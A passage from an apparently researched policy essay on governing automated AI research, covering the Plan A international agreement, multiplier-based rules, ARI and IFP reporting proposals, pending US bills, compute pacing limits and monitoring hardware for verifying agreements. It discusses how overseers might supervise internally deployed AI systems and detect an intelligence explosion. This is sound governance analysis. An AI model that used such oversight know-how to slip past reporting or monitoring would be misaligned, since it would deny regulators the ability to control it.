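The optimism about politics matters more than the date. One reader of the announcement objected that the plan needs political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and ignores their simpler option of taking over the AI companies. In reply to another critique, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors conceded that the plan was "relatively structureless". Apart from transparency and the threat of destruction, countries would have to settle matters case by case, which the author still considered a significant improvement.

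Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. He sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

### Rules that depend on a multiplier

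The dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold of a doubled pace shows how slowly a rule tied to a multiplier can work. Nearly four months passed between the mid-July models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold and the company's statement to shareholders that it might do so soon. That is more than seven months of progress at twice the normal pace, and would be almost eight years of progress at 25 times. ARI also points out that a developer can rewrite its own commitments whenever it likes.

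Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, propose three priorities for governments:

- See how far companies have automated AI research.
- Develop ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion.
- Prepare society to adapt to one.

Reporting comes first in practice, because nobody can set a sensible limit without the data. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, which researchers need to know to estimate *r*. Companies would also report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are improving, to show whether an explosion had begun. They would also disclose who decides to use a new system internally, how people supervise it, and what has gone wrong.

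Two bills in Congress would require part of this. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research.

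ARI and IFP disagree about how much to make compulsory. ARI would require confidential quarterly reports on automation and notice of any major change within four business days. IFP wants companies to publish their research data voluntarily and would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave. ARI's approach has the better chance of producing figures that outsiders can compare, because companies have little reason to volunteer data that might bring tighter rules. IFP's approach would let independent researchers check whatever the companies released.

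A high multiplier would also undermine ARI's criteria for which developers to cover. Its rules would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and used at least 10^26 operations for a model. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a developer would need about 15 months to match such a model with a tenth of the compute. With a multiplier of 25, it would need 18 days. ARI expects the compute threshold to become less accurate and asks the regulator to revise it on a fixed cycle, which works only if progress is slow enough for the threshold to stay useful between revisions.

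Other limits would apply directly to the feedback loop. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP interprets pacing as a rule that companies would move chips and staff to safety research, defences or products for customers if automated research crossed a threshold that experts had set beforehand. Kokotajlo suggests limiting research to 20% of a company's compute and leaving 80% for customers. If a company now gives research 60%, this limit would cut its research compute to a third of the current level, which the AI Futures Project estimates would slow an intelligence explosion by a factor of about 2.4.

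If the loop turned out to be weak, such a limit would delay useful work to prevent an intelligence explosion that wasn't coming. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed limits to slow every company except a favoured one, much as the President does in AI 2027's hopeful ending.

### Measures worth having at any multiplier

IFP prefers policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. Incident reports and whistleblower protection meet that standard, because the Hugging Face break-in was worth knowing about regardless of what it implied for the pace of research. Better protection against model theft also meets it, as does a government body that can test the newest models. IFP would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year and let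 it place staff inside AI companies.

Regular reports are useful at any multiplier, but at high ones they need to be combined with triggers for faster notice. A quarterly figure can show a company moving from 1.5 to 2, but in AI 2027 the move from 25 to 250 takes only three months. Notice within days would help, provided officials had already decided how to respond. This favours conditional rules over discretion, and is why Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans in advance. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* raises a similar concern that AI that speeds up its own development will create problems existing institutions aren't equipped to handle.

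The equipment for checking compliance with an international agreement takes the longest to prepare. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years to get ready, and Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. If the feedback loop is as strong as AI 2027 assumes, equipment started after the takeoff began would arrive after superintelligence. If governments start early and the loop stays weak, they will have spent a modest sum on tools that could also help enforce chip export rules.
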